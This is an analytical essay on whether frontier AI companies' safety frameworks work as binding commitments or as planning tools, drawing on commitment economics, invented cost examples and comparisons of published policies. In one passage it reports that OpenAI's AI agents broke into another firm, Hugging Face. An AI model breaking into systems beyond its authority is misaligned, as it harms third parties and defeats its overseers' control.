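# Do frontier AI safety frameworks work as binding commitments or as planning exercises?

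## What a safety framework is, and two accounts of what it does

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its most capable AI models for severe dangers and responding to what it finds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's first policy (2023) used almost the same measure. Frameworks usually cover help with biological and chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Companies deal with lesser harms, such as bias and misinformation, under other rules.

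The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists five parts of a safety framework in *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*: the dangers a company looks for, the thresholds at which they become unacceptable, the tests, the safeguards, and the rules on who is responsible. To show how these fit together, the example below follows an invented model, Heron, through the April 2025 version of OpenAI's procedure.

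### One model, from test to release

OpenAI's work begins before Heron exists. For each danger the company tracks, its staff write a threat model, which sets out how a capable AI system could lead to mass harm. They use it to derive capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which OpenAI wants stronger safeguards. Biology and chemistry share two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, approves the threat models.

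Once Heron is far enough along, staff put it through automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that counts as a sign the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of Heron that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether Heron has crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and better evidence, such as a laboratory study or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. The scores inform the decision but don't settle it, because OpenAI leaves room for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

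Suppose the group decides that Heron has reached High in biology. This triggers an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases Heron. It must also protect Heron's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Staff list the ways someone could use Heron to cause biological harm and match each with a defence. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for users who get round the refusals, and limit some uses to trusted customers. A second document, the Safeguards Report, records how well each defence works and how much risk remains.

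The Safety Advisory Group also reads this report. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others, but it cannot block anything. The chief executive, who also answers for OpenAI's commercial results, makes the final decision on whether a safety finding will delay a product, or designates someone else to make it. Whoever decides may accept the remaining risk and may even act without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. Outsiders may test the model or its safeguards where OpenAI thinks this warranted and feasible, but they have no vote.

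If Heron had reached Critical, the written framework would have imposed a stricter requirement: OpenAI was to halt further development until it specified safeguards for that level, which it had not yet done. The framework also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To use it, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

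Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and applied them to training as well as release. Anthropic promised to test a model in training after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used, adjusted for better methods). It would stop training if the tests showed warning signs and the security for the next level was not ready. Because a model might cross a threshold between tests, the company set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. A Responsible Scaling Officer was to report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body, on how well the company was carrying out the policy. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

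### Where frameworks came from

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer name the abilities it could not handle safely with its present safeguards, test for them, and pause if they appeared before its safeguards had improved enough. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only where tests found danger. It also proposed an escape clause, under which a developer that went ahead because of reckless rivals would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

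Anthropic, which had consulted METR, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. OpenAI followed on December 18 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on May 17, 2024.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments obtained a joint promise from 16 companies. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), companies without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In extreme cases, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier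 AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. By then frameworks were no longer purely voluntary everywhere, because California and the European Union had begun to write requirements for them into their rules.

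### Binding and planning

On the binding account, a framework makes a company do what it would otherwise find too hard when it reaches a threshold. By then it has already paid for the training, its staff want to ship, and competitors may be weeks behind. The company therefore promises in advance, while the promise is still easy to make, and in public, so that breaking it later will hurt the company. METR described the idea this way in 2023, saying that a developer that adopts such a policy has to get its safeguards working before it builds models that would be too dangerous without them.

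Anthropic described its policy in similar terms. The policy included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or delay release whenever the company's models outran its safeguards, and Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

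On the planning account, the benefit comes from writing and running the framework. The company has to work out which dangers matter, which tests would reveal them, and whom to tell when a test comes back positive. Safeguards take months to build, and a company that has already identified a danger can start on them early. These benefits don't depend on a penalty for breaking a promise. Google DeepMind introduced its framework largely in these terms. Dragan and colleagues called it "exploratory", hoped it would help the company prepare, and wanted any response to a dangerous capability to take account of benefits as well as risks.

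OpenAI gave the plainest statement of this account in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI created its framework as "a guide for identifying progress in capability and then planning" what to do as new abilities emerged. The framework itself uses stronger language than "guide": "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards".

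Anthropic mixed the two accounts as well. Its first policy left the higher safety levels undefined, and Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it", which sounds more like planning than a contract. The two accounts are compatible unless the plan calls for something the company no longer wants to do. METR had advertised its proposal as a way to "plan, prioritize and enforce".

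A forcing function lies between these two accounts. It is a public target that drives work because missing it would embarrass the company. Like a binding promise, it needs an audience, but a company that misses the target may carry on. Anthropic (2026), looking back over two and a half years, put "an internal forcing function" first among the ways it had hoped its policy would work. It hoped staff would treat safeguards as launch requirements and so build them faster. The company credits the policy with its classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. In the same revision, it dropped the pause commitment and introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals on which it grades itself.

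The framework may also have made no difference. A company whose leaders already fear biological weapons might build classifiers without a policy, and a company that has had a frightening accident might tighten its security without consulting a threshold. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to early evidence about Astra and to an incident in which the company's AI agents had broken into another firm, Hugging Face. A company with no framework would also have had the second reason. Anthropic's claim about its classifiers has the same weakness, since nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done in 2025 without its policy.

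### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about four things that outsiders can at least partly observe.

| What to look for | If frameworks bind | If they work as planning | If they change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly delays | The company holds back a model whose safeguards are not ready, even while rivals advance | Delays are few, because the company prepared; if caught unprepared, it weighs the cost and may go ahead | Delays occur only where an accident, a customer or a government would have caused them anyway |
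| Rewriting of the text | The company seldom loosens it, least of all with a threshold close | The company revises it often, in both directions, as it learns | The company loosens it shortly before it would cost something |
| Safeguards ready on time | They are ready, or the release waits | Work starts well before the threshold, and they are usually ready | Work starts when an accident or a competitor prompts it |
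| Candid reporting of dangers | The company is tempted to find that a model falls just short | Reports come early and frankly, since a finding costs little | Reports contain what suits the company |

If a safety framework acts as a forcing function, we should see the company work in bursts before public deadlines, admit to missing some targets, and hold back few models.

Delays are the most informative of the four, but only when the safeguards are late. If the safeguards are ready, the company releases on schedule whichever account is right, so an on-time release doesn't show whether a promise or a plan made the company work hard in advance. A delay is also stronger evidence of binding when the company loses more by waiting. A two-week wait for a model with no close competitor is weak evidence, while a missed quarter of sales would be strong evidence.

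It is harder to judge from a revision whether a framework binds the company that wrote it. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for their own revision, so a new version is not a sign of bad faith. The direction and timing of the changes are better evidence. If a company relaxes a requirement a month before its next model would have triggered it, the framework appears not to be binding, but the company may also have learned something that justifies the change. Anthropic, for example, reported that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated, which would be an honest reason to rewrite them.

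That ambiguity matters most for companies' candour about risk. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Anthropic says that in such cases it assumed the risk was high and put the safeguards in place, which it could do at what it called reasonable cost. When the safeguards do not exist yet and the alternative is to stop, the same uncertain result gives a company a strong reason to assume the risk is low, and a more binding promise strengthens that reason.

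Vague wording weakens all four tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of the twelve published frameworks, found many promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

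## When a promise that can be rewritten still binds

A company that publishes a safety framework can also rewrite it. Governments and central banks likewise make many of the rules they are supposed to follow, and economists have spent half a century studying when such rules hold.

### Why a government abandons its own best plan

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the standard account of what economists call time inconsistency, where the best plan made in advance is no longer the best course when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. Builders know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood, so they build, and the government builds the levees.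 It breaks its promise even though its aims have not changed and it was neither ignorant nor short-sighted.

Kydland and Prescott prove the point with two periods. Let S be the value of the outcome, x₁ and x₂ what the public does in each period, and π₂ the government's policy in the second. A government that chooses afresh in the second period takes x₁ as given and sets

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

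But the public chose x₁ by guessing what π₂ would be. The best advance plan therefore adds (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] to the left-hand side. This term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of that behaviour. In the example, it stands for the houses. The two plans are the same only if this term is zero.

Events can follow the same order with a safety framework. A company promises to pause at a threshold. Partly because of that promise, researchers who worry about AI take jobs there and lawmakers put off regulation. By the time a model reaches the threshold, they have already made those choices, so the company gains less from keeping its word, and the model is worth a great deal. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made roughly this charge against Anthropic in a 2026 exchange reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy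 v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's staff had used the company's commitments to recruit and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting but asked how it had hurt the prospects for regulation.

One remedy comes from Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining and deterrence in the 1950s and 1960s. He argued that a party can gain by giving up some of its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this will expect it to fight. An AI company could do something similar by giving an outside body the power to block a release. OpenAI's framework leaves that power with the company's own leaders.

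### Room for second thoughts

Making a commitment irreversible is a mistake if the developer may later have a good reason to abandon it. A rule can allow for some of these reasons in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule may set different responses for different circumstances. An if-then commitment is a rule of this type, but it works only for circumstances that its writers foresaw.

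In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) modeled a person deciding how much to save. The person benefits from keeping some options open because they expect to learn more about their needs later, but also from closing some off because they expect temptation. In the model, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. For an AI company, the counterpart would be a minimum set of safeguards that it keeps whatever happens, with more discretion over anything beyond that.

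*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can also include "money-burning", a pure loss that benefits nobody. The loss can help because it puts a price on flexibility. If people must forfeit part of their savings to withdraw early, they will do it only when the need is real.

Susanne Lohmann applied a similar idea to central banks in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. As an escape clause, the government keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would do the government some harm. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth that harm, so the banker keeps inflation low. When an extreme shock hits, the banker gives way, knowing that the government would otherwise accept the harm and take over.

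A company that used METR's original escape clause would have to admit that its work was no longer safe. How much that would deter it depends on how badly its employees, its board and the authorities would react.

### What it costs to keep the rule

Suppose that Heron, the invented model, belongs to a company called Alder. Heron has crossed a threshold, and the safeguards that Alder's framework requires won't be ready for three months. Each month of waiting costs Alder $100 million in lost business, after subtracting what Alder itself gains from a lower risk of accidents.

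Alder has three options. It can wait to release Heron, which costs $300 million. It can secretly break the rule and release Heron now, but it estimates a 50% chance that outsiders would find out. Lost customers, staff departures and legal trouble would then cost it $1 billion, so the expected cost is $500 million. Or it can openly rewrite the rule and then release Heron, which would cost $400 million through staff departures, bad press and suspicion from regulators. Waiting costs the least, so Alder keeps the rule even though it could rewrite it at any time.

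Alder waits only if D < pL and D < R, where D is the cost of delay, p the chance that outsiders discover the breach, L the loss if they do, and R the cost of rewriting the promise. The table changes one or two of these values at a time.

| Case (costs in $ million) | Wait | Break quietly | Rewrite | Alder's cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 500 | 400 | Waits |
| The safeguards are six months late | 600 | 500 | 400 | Rewrites |
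| A rival's launch raises the cost of delay to $150 million a month | 450 | 500 | 400 | Rewrites |
| The chance of discovery falls to one in five | 300 | 200 | 400 | Breaks the rule |
| A rival has already dropped the same promise, so a revision draws little notice | 300 | 500 | 100 | Rewrites |
| The safeguards are six months late, and a new fine raises the loss from discovery to $10 billion | 600 | 5,000 | 400 | Rewrites |

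If waiting costs Alder $100 million a month, its rule can hold back a model for up to four months. The fine in the last row doesn't lengthen that, because Alder can still rewrite the rule for less than it would cost to break it. Getting Alder to accept a longer wait requires making the rule more expensive to rewrite as well as to break.

The rule can also have no effect for the opposite reason. If Alder's leaders fear an accident so much that they would rather wait, D is below zero and they keep Heron off the market with or without a framework. The promise changes the decision only when Alder would lose something by waiting, but less than it would lose by taking the least damaging way out of the promise.

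Alder might decide whether to revise its rule before a model is ready. Suppose it sees an even chance that next year's model will face a six-month delay. If it waits, it has an even chance of paying $400 million for a last-minute revision, an average of $200 million. Revising the rule today might cost only $150 million, because nobody could connect the change to a product awaiting release. Alder would then revise it today, and outsiders would never see a broken promise or a pause.

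Each revision probably makes the next one easier, because people who have watched a company rewrite its rule rely on it less and have less reason to be angry when it changes again. But they need not dismiss the rule altogether. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best possible plan, has an incentive to abandon it, and does so with a fixed probability. The paper calls this "quasi commitment", with full commitment and full discretion as its two extremes. Employees and regulators could similarly estimate the probability that a company will keep to its safety framework.

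### When the test result is unclear

So far everyone has agreed that Heron crossed the threshold. Suppose instead that Alder's staff have mixed results and think there is a 60% chance that Heron crossed it.

If Alder declares that Heron has crossed the threshold, it must wait three months, which would cost $300 million. If it declares that Heron is below the threshold, it loses $1 billion only if Heron is over it, someone later proves this, and outsiders conclude that Alder should have known. Alder puts the chance of all three at 12%, so the expected cost is $120 million. Alder therefore has a strong reason to declare Heron below the threshold, even though its own evidence, on balance, suggests otherwise. With the same results, Alder would declare the threshold crossed if the safeguards were ready and cost only $50 million to run.

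A stricter rule gives Alder more reason to hide a crossing. If a crossing required a six-month halt, Alder would rewrite the rule rather than wait, so declaring a crossing would cost it $400 million. It would then declare one only if the chance of exposure were above 40%, up from 30% under the earlier rule. A heavy penalty for hiding a crossing would make Alder more likely to declare it, and so would anything that makes exposure more likely. An outside tester who saw the raw results might raise the chance of exposure to 45%, and Alder would then do better to declare the crossing under either rule.

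This can happen without anyone at Alder lying, because staff can commission one more study or settle on a narrower reading of the threshold. The company profits from delaying the testing if it treats the model as safe until the evidence is conclusive, but not if it treats the model as dangerous until then, as Anthropic says it did with biology in 2025.

An escape clause in Anthropic's earlier policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had gone ahead without equivalent ones. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that the added risk is small even when it isn't.

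### Karnofsky's case against rigid promises

The dispute over these incentives became public in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and led the writing of Anthropic's new version, though the post gives his own views.

In his account, the forcing function required only the prospect of embarrassment, not an ironclad promise. He now thinks it works best when the target is ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial", meaning still worth hitting if circumstances change. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, in which a runner gets a better time by trying for a personal record than for the world record. He counts resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer dangerous requests, among the achievable targets. He thought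 protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable on the timescale that mattered unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years.

Even an achievable target can be a bad one. A company that promises to stop thieves from copying its model's weights may neglect duller security work that would guard against more kinds of attack. Karnofsky says a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the company foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

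Alder's unclear test illustrates Karnofsky's other argument. If Anthropic had declared one of the highest thresholds crossed, it would have had to stop or slow down. Karnofsky reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the threshold had not been crossed, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He also doubts that stopping would have done much good. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet persuade others that it is high. He thinks a company that paused in that zone would look alarmist and that its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

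### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" in comments that Mowshowitz reprints, and said that pausing merely to honour it would have been the wrong move. He objected to the word "commitment", arguing that a company cannot find out which firm commitments work best by making one after another, because then none of them is firm. He also held that Anthropic should answer for breaking a promise even if it was right to break it. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when conditions are unfavourable, since keeping it is easy the rest of the time.

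Karnofsky complained that outsiders had treated the policy as a "sacred cow". Mowshowitz replied that people's anger at a broken promise was what had enforced it. He expects public goals to make good behaviour more likely, but to be weak once a company's leaders decide against them.

Karnofsky anticipated part of this when he wrote that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing". He granted that the new policy obliges Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps but doesn't oblige it to make them good. He hopes that outsiders will compare what companies publish, so that good work by one puts pressure on the rest. He also found rewriting the policy long and laborious, having begun pushing for the new version a year earlier. He wants revisions to be easier than that but still to involve some friction.

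Habryka's objection is right if rewriting the promise costs Alder nothing, because Alder would then never accept a wait that cost it anything. If rewriting costs $400 million, Alder is still free to do it, but the promise holds for four months. People who told outsiders that such a promise would hold at any price were wrong, but it is also wrong to conclude that it was worthless.

The harder disagreement is over what should discourage companies from rewriting their commitments. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a looser rule is a worse one. If outsiders can tell good revisions from bad, this approach deters only the bad ones. Often they can't tell, because the company holds most of the evidence about its models and its security. In those cases, a general suspicion of loosening is crude but may be most of what deters rewriting. A slow internal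 process also deters it, but hinders good revisions as much as bad ones.

Suppose Alder does what Karnofsky recommends and replaces its rule with a public target, and that missing the target costs it $80 million in embarrassment. Alder now admits that Heron is over the threshold, because admitting it costs at most $80 million and denying it still risks $120 million. But any delay longer than about 24 days costs more than the embarrassment, so Alder no longer waits, and Heron goes on sale three months before its safeguards are ready. Williams and Freund expect something similar from Anthropic's change. They think a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and still justifies release will not provoke the reaction that a broken pause commitment would have. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept, and they had already thought a pause unlikely.

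The numbers are also relevant to Karnofsky's runner. Well before Heron is finished, Alder has to decide how much extra to spend on having the safeguards ready in time. It is worth spending up to the cost of being late multiplied by the increase in the chance of being on time. If extra work on an achievable safeguard raises that chance by 40 percentage points, Alder would spend up to $120 million under the old rule, where lateness costs $300 million, and up to $32 million under the public target, where it costs $80 million. For a nearly impossible safeguard, extra work might raise the chance by two percentage points, and Alder would spend only $8 million even if being late cost $400 million.

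So Karnofsky is right that a mild target within reach can lead to more work than a severe one out of reach. But the severe rule on the achievable safeguard led to the most work. His argument about achievability is therefore a reason to choose better targets, not to soften the consequences for companies that miss them. The case for softer consequences depends on his other claims, that severe consequences distort the testing and that nobody can pick the right targets years ahead. Thomas supports the second claim, saying that sensible, precise thresholds had proved extremely hard to write so far in advance.

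Amador and colleagues' minimum level of savings suggests a compromise in which a company firmly commits to safeguards it knows it can maintain and keeps discretion over the rest. Anthropic's new policy somewhat resembles this. According to Williams and Freund, it promises to keep the existing ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do. This rules out weakening those protections, but it doesn't make the company wait for safeguards it has yet to build.

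### What planning can do by itself

Planning can make it easier for a developer to have safeguards ready, whereas a promise gives the developer more to lose by going ahead without them.

The simplest way is through information. If early tests suggest that Heron will cross the threshold in a year, Alder can start on the safeguards now, and the safeguards might be three months late instead of six. In the table, the company rewrites its rule when the delay is six months but keeps it when the delay is three. A test can help in this way only if at least one possible result would change what the company does. Testing may still inform outsiders even if Alder would release Heron on the same day whatever the results.

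A plan can also assign duties. Blocking dangerous requests takes work from researchers, engineers, sales staff and the partners who host the model, and most of them have other priorities. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with getting such people to work together. Someone responsible for finishing the safeguard may succeed without the threat of a pause, provided they have a budget and the authority to overrule a manager who would rather ship something else.

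Preparing a response saves time when a bad result arrives, because the company already knows which features it can switch off, which customers it must call and who makes the decision. Writing the plan may even change what the company's leaders want. An executive who has worked through how an attacker would use Heron might take the danger more seriously than one who has only seen a test score.

Planning helps little when the obstacle is something other than a lack of preparation. Karnofsky quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that its highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible", and assigning duties won't change that in time for the next release. Planning also doesn't change the company's incentives during whatever delay remains. Suppose good planning cuts Alder's delay from six months to three, but Alder has made no promise, and releasing without waiting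 would cost it only $80 million in embarrassment. Waiting would still cost $300 million, so Alder releases. Planning is enough by itself only if it removes nearly all the delay. It may also add nothing if Alder's engineers would have built the same safeguards anyway, for example because large customers were asking for them.

In a *TIME* interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry about Anthropic's change. A threshold that can halt development gives a company a definite moment to raise the alarm. Without one, Painter feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment prompts anyone to act.

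A company could guard against this without promising to pause. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic require its board to approve any release above a set level of capability. A vote might delay Alder by a week and cost it a few million dollars. Breaking or rewriting the rule would cost far more in every case in the table, so Alder would keep the promise, although the board could still vote to release.

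## How much the published texts commit to

Alder's rule had a definite trigger and a definite consequence, so anyone who saw the test results could tell whether the company had kept it. Many real frameworks lack one or the other. A company with a vague enough rule doesn't have to break or rewrite it, because almost anything the company does will comply with it.

The wording matters most when a model is ready before its safeguards are. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. These totals cover very different promises. Microsoft writes that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, while NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR counts both as conditions for halting development.

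### If the safeguards are not ready

The table sorts the clauses in five leading developers' frameworks into duties, intentions and discretionary clauses. In a duty, the company states what it will do. In an intention, it describes a standard but doesn't say what follows if it falls short. A discretionary clause lets the company choose what to do when the time comes.

Anthropic's clauses date from July 2026, and the others come from the versions METR compared in December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing its framework, but on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

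| Company | Situation | What the company undertakes | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | Duty |
| Anthropic | All rivals with such models can make that argument | To delay until it matches their safety measures | Duty |
| Anthropic | Any other case | To "strongly consider pausing" | Discretion |
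| OpenAI | A model reaches High | Not to release it until the risk is "sufficiently minimized" | Duty |
| OpenAI | A model reaches Critical | To halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Duty |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a threshold for misuse | To release it only after an internal body accepts the case for its safety | Duty to hold the review, discretion over the standard |
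| Meta | A model reaches High | Not to release it | Duty |
| Meta | A model reaches Critical and Meta cannot reduce the risk | To stop development | Duty |
| xAI | A model is due for release | To keep it answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | Intention |
| xAI | The risks are "material and unjustifiable" | It "may" temporarily shut the system down | Discretion |

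Most of these are duties, but their conditions are often narrow. Anthropic calls a model highly capable only if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research done by AI has dramatically sped up progress. Even then, the duty to delay depends on clear or strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. If three companies are within months of each other and one has poor safeguards, neither duty applies and Anthropic may carry on. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

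Anthropic accepts some procedural duties in that situation. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in its decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If it also judges the risk across the industry to be high, Anthropic must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. An outsider could check most of these duties, but none requires the company to wait.

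OpenAI's duties cover more situations, but they depend on what the chief executive accepts as "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the result was not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not settled how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

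Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would accept a risk, but does not state when it must stop. It might accept a risk because it has reached the level of security it recommends for such a model, or it might "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate, for instance because other models with similar abilities are no better protected. METR counts this as a condition for halting, but in practice the company would halt only if its own reviewers rejected a model.

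Meta makes the plainest promise to stop, but it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could lead to catastrophe. A model that only matched a dangerous one already on the market might not qualify. Meta would first pause while its staff looked for other barriers between the attack and the catastrophe. If they found any, Meta would add new scenarios to its framework and assess the model again.

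xAI's limit on restricted questions is unusual because a tester could check it against a number. xAI sets another number for honesty, requiring a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. A company can make a promise easy to check and still ask very little of itself.

### Scoring all twelve

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve documents for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria from an earlier scheme that Siméon Campos and others based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it will accept from each danger.

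The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 25% for a partial treatment and 75% for a detailed one with minor gaps. They scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". They then combined the scores into four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The study includes the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

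Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the pause commitment. When the researchers revised the study in 2026, they noted the new policy but did not score it.

Low scores are unsurprising, since the criteria describe what industries with decades of experience do, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. Comparing the companies with one another is more revealing. A company that adopted the best provision from any company's framework for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. In governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so a lack of known methods is a weak excuse for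 AI companies that leave them out. In risk analysis it would score only 39%, which may mean that nobody has yet worked out good methods.

The 54% probably overstates what a company could easily achieve. Taking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion also favours the marks where scorers were most generous. Companies outside the leading five hold the top mark on 16 of the criteria, and the study acknowledges that an ambitious promise is easier to publish when there is little pressure to carry it out. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

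No company scored above 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50%. OpenAI's framework did not cover withdrawing a model already on sale. The other eight companies scored 25% or less. Microsoft was among them, although its promise to pause looks firmer than xAI's statement that it "may" do so. METR, reading the same documents, listed Microsoft but not xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development.

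The study also reports that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, though xAI's limit of 1 in 20 looks like one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring takes judgment. If two groups of specialists can't agree on which companies have promised to stop, a journalist or a regulator will struggle to show that a company has broken its promise.

### Better for learning than for accountability

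Stelling and colleagues conclude that the documents suit internal learning better than outside accountability, but take no position on which purpose a framework should serve. Companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" to leave decisions for later, and they often promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Google DeepMind, for instance, describes "iterative and flexible tailoring" of its measures. This flexibility leaves outsiders with little to check before a danger arises, though it may be sensible while the science is still developing.

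Judged by their texts alone, most frameworks make weak promises and also lack the detail a plan needs. The weak promises seem to favour the planning account over the binding one, but many frameworks don't specify which safeguards staff should build or who is in charge of them. OpenAI describes the security it needs for High models at some length but not for Critical ones. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. NVIDIA does promise regular safety drills, as one would expect in a planning document.

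Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a company that does careful work but keeps the details private would score badly. It might keep them private because a detailed public promise can create legal liability. Some relevant material also appears in other documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, and its Preparedness Framework together describe the company's practices.

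A good score can also mislead. A company earns marks for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and for hiring auditors even if they lack the expertise or independence to find problems. The score also doesn't show whether the company does what it wrote. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a published summary of a model's tests, although it had promised to share its results.

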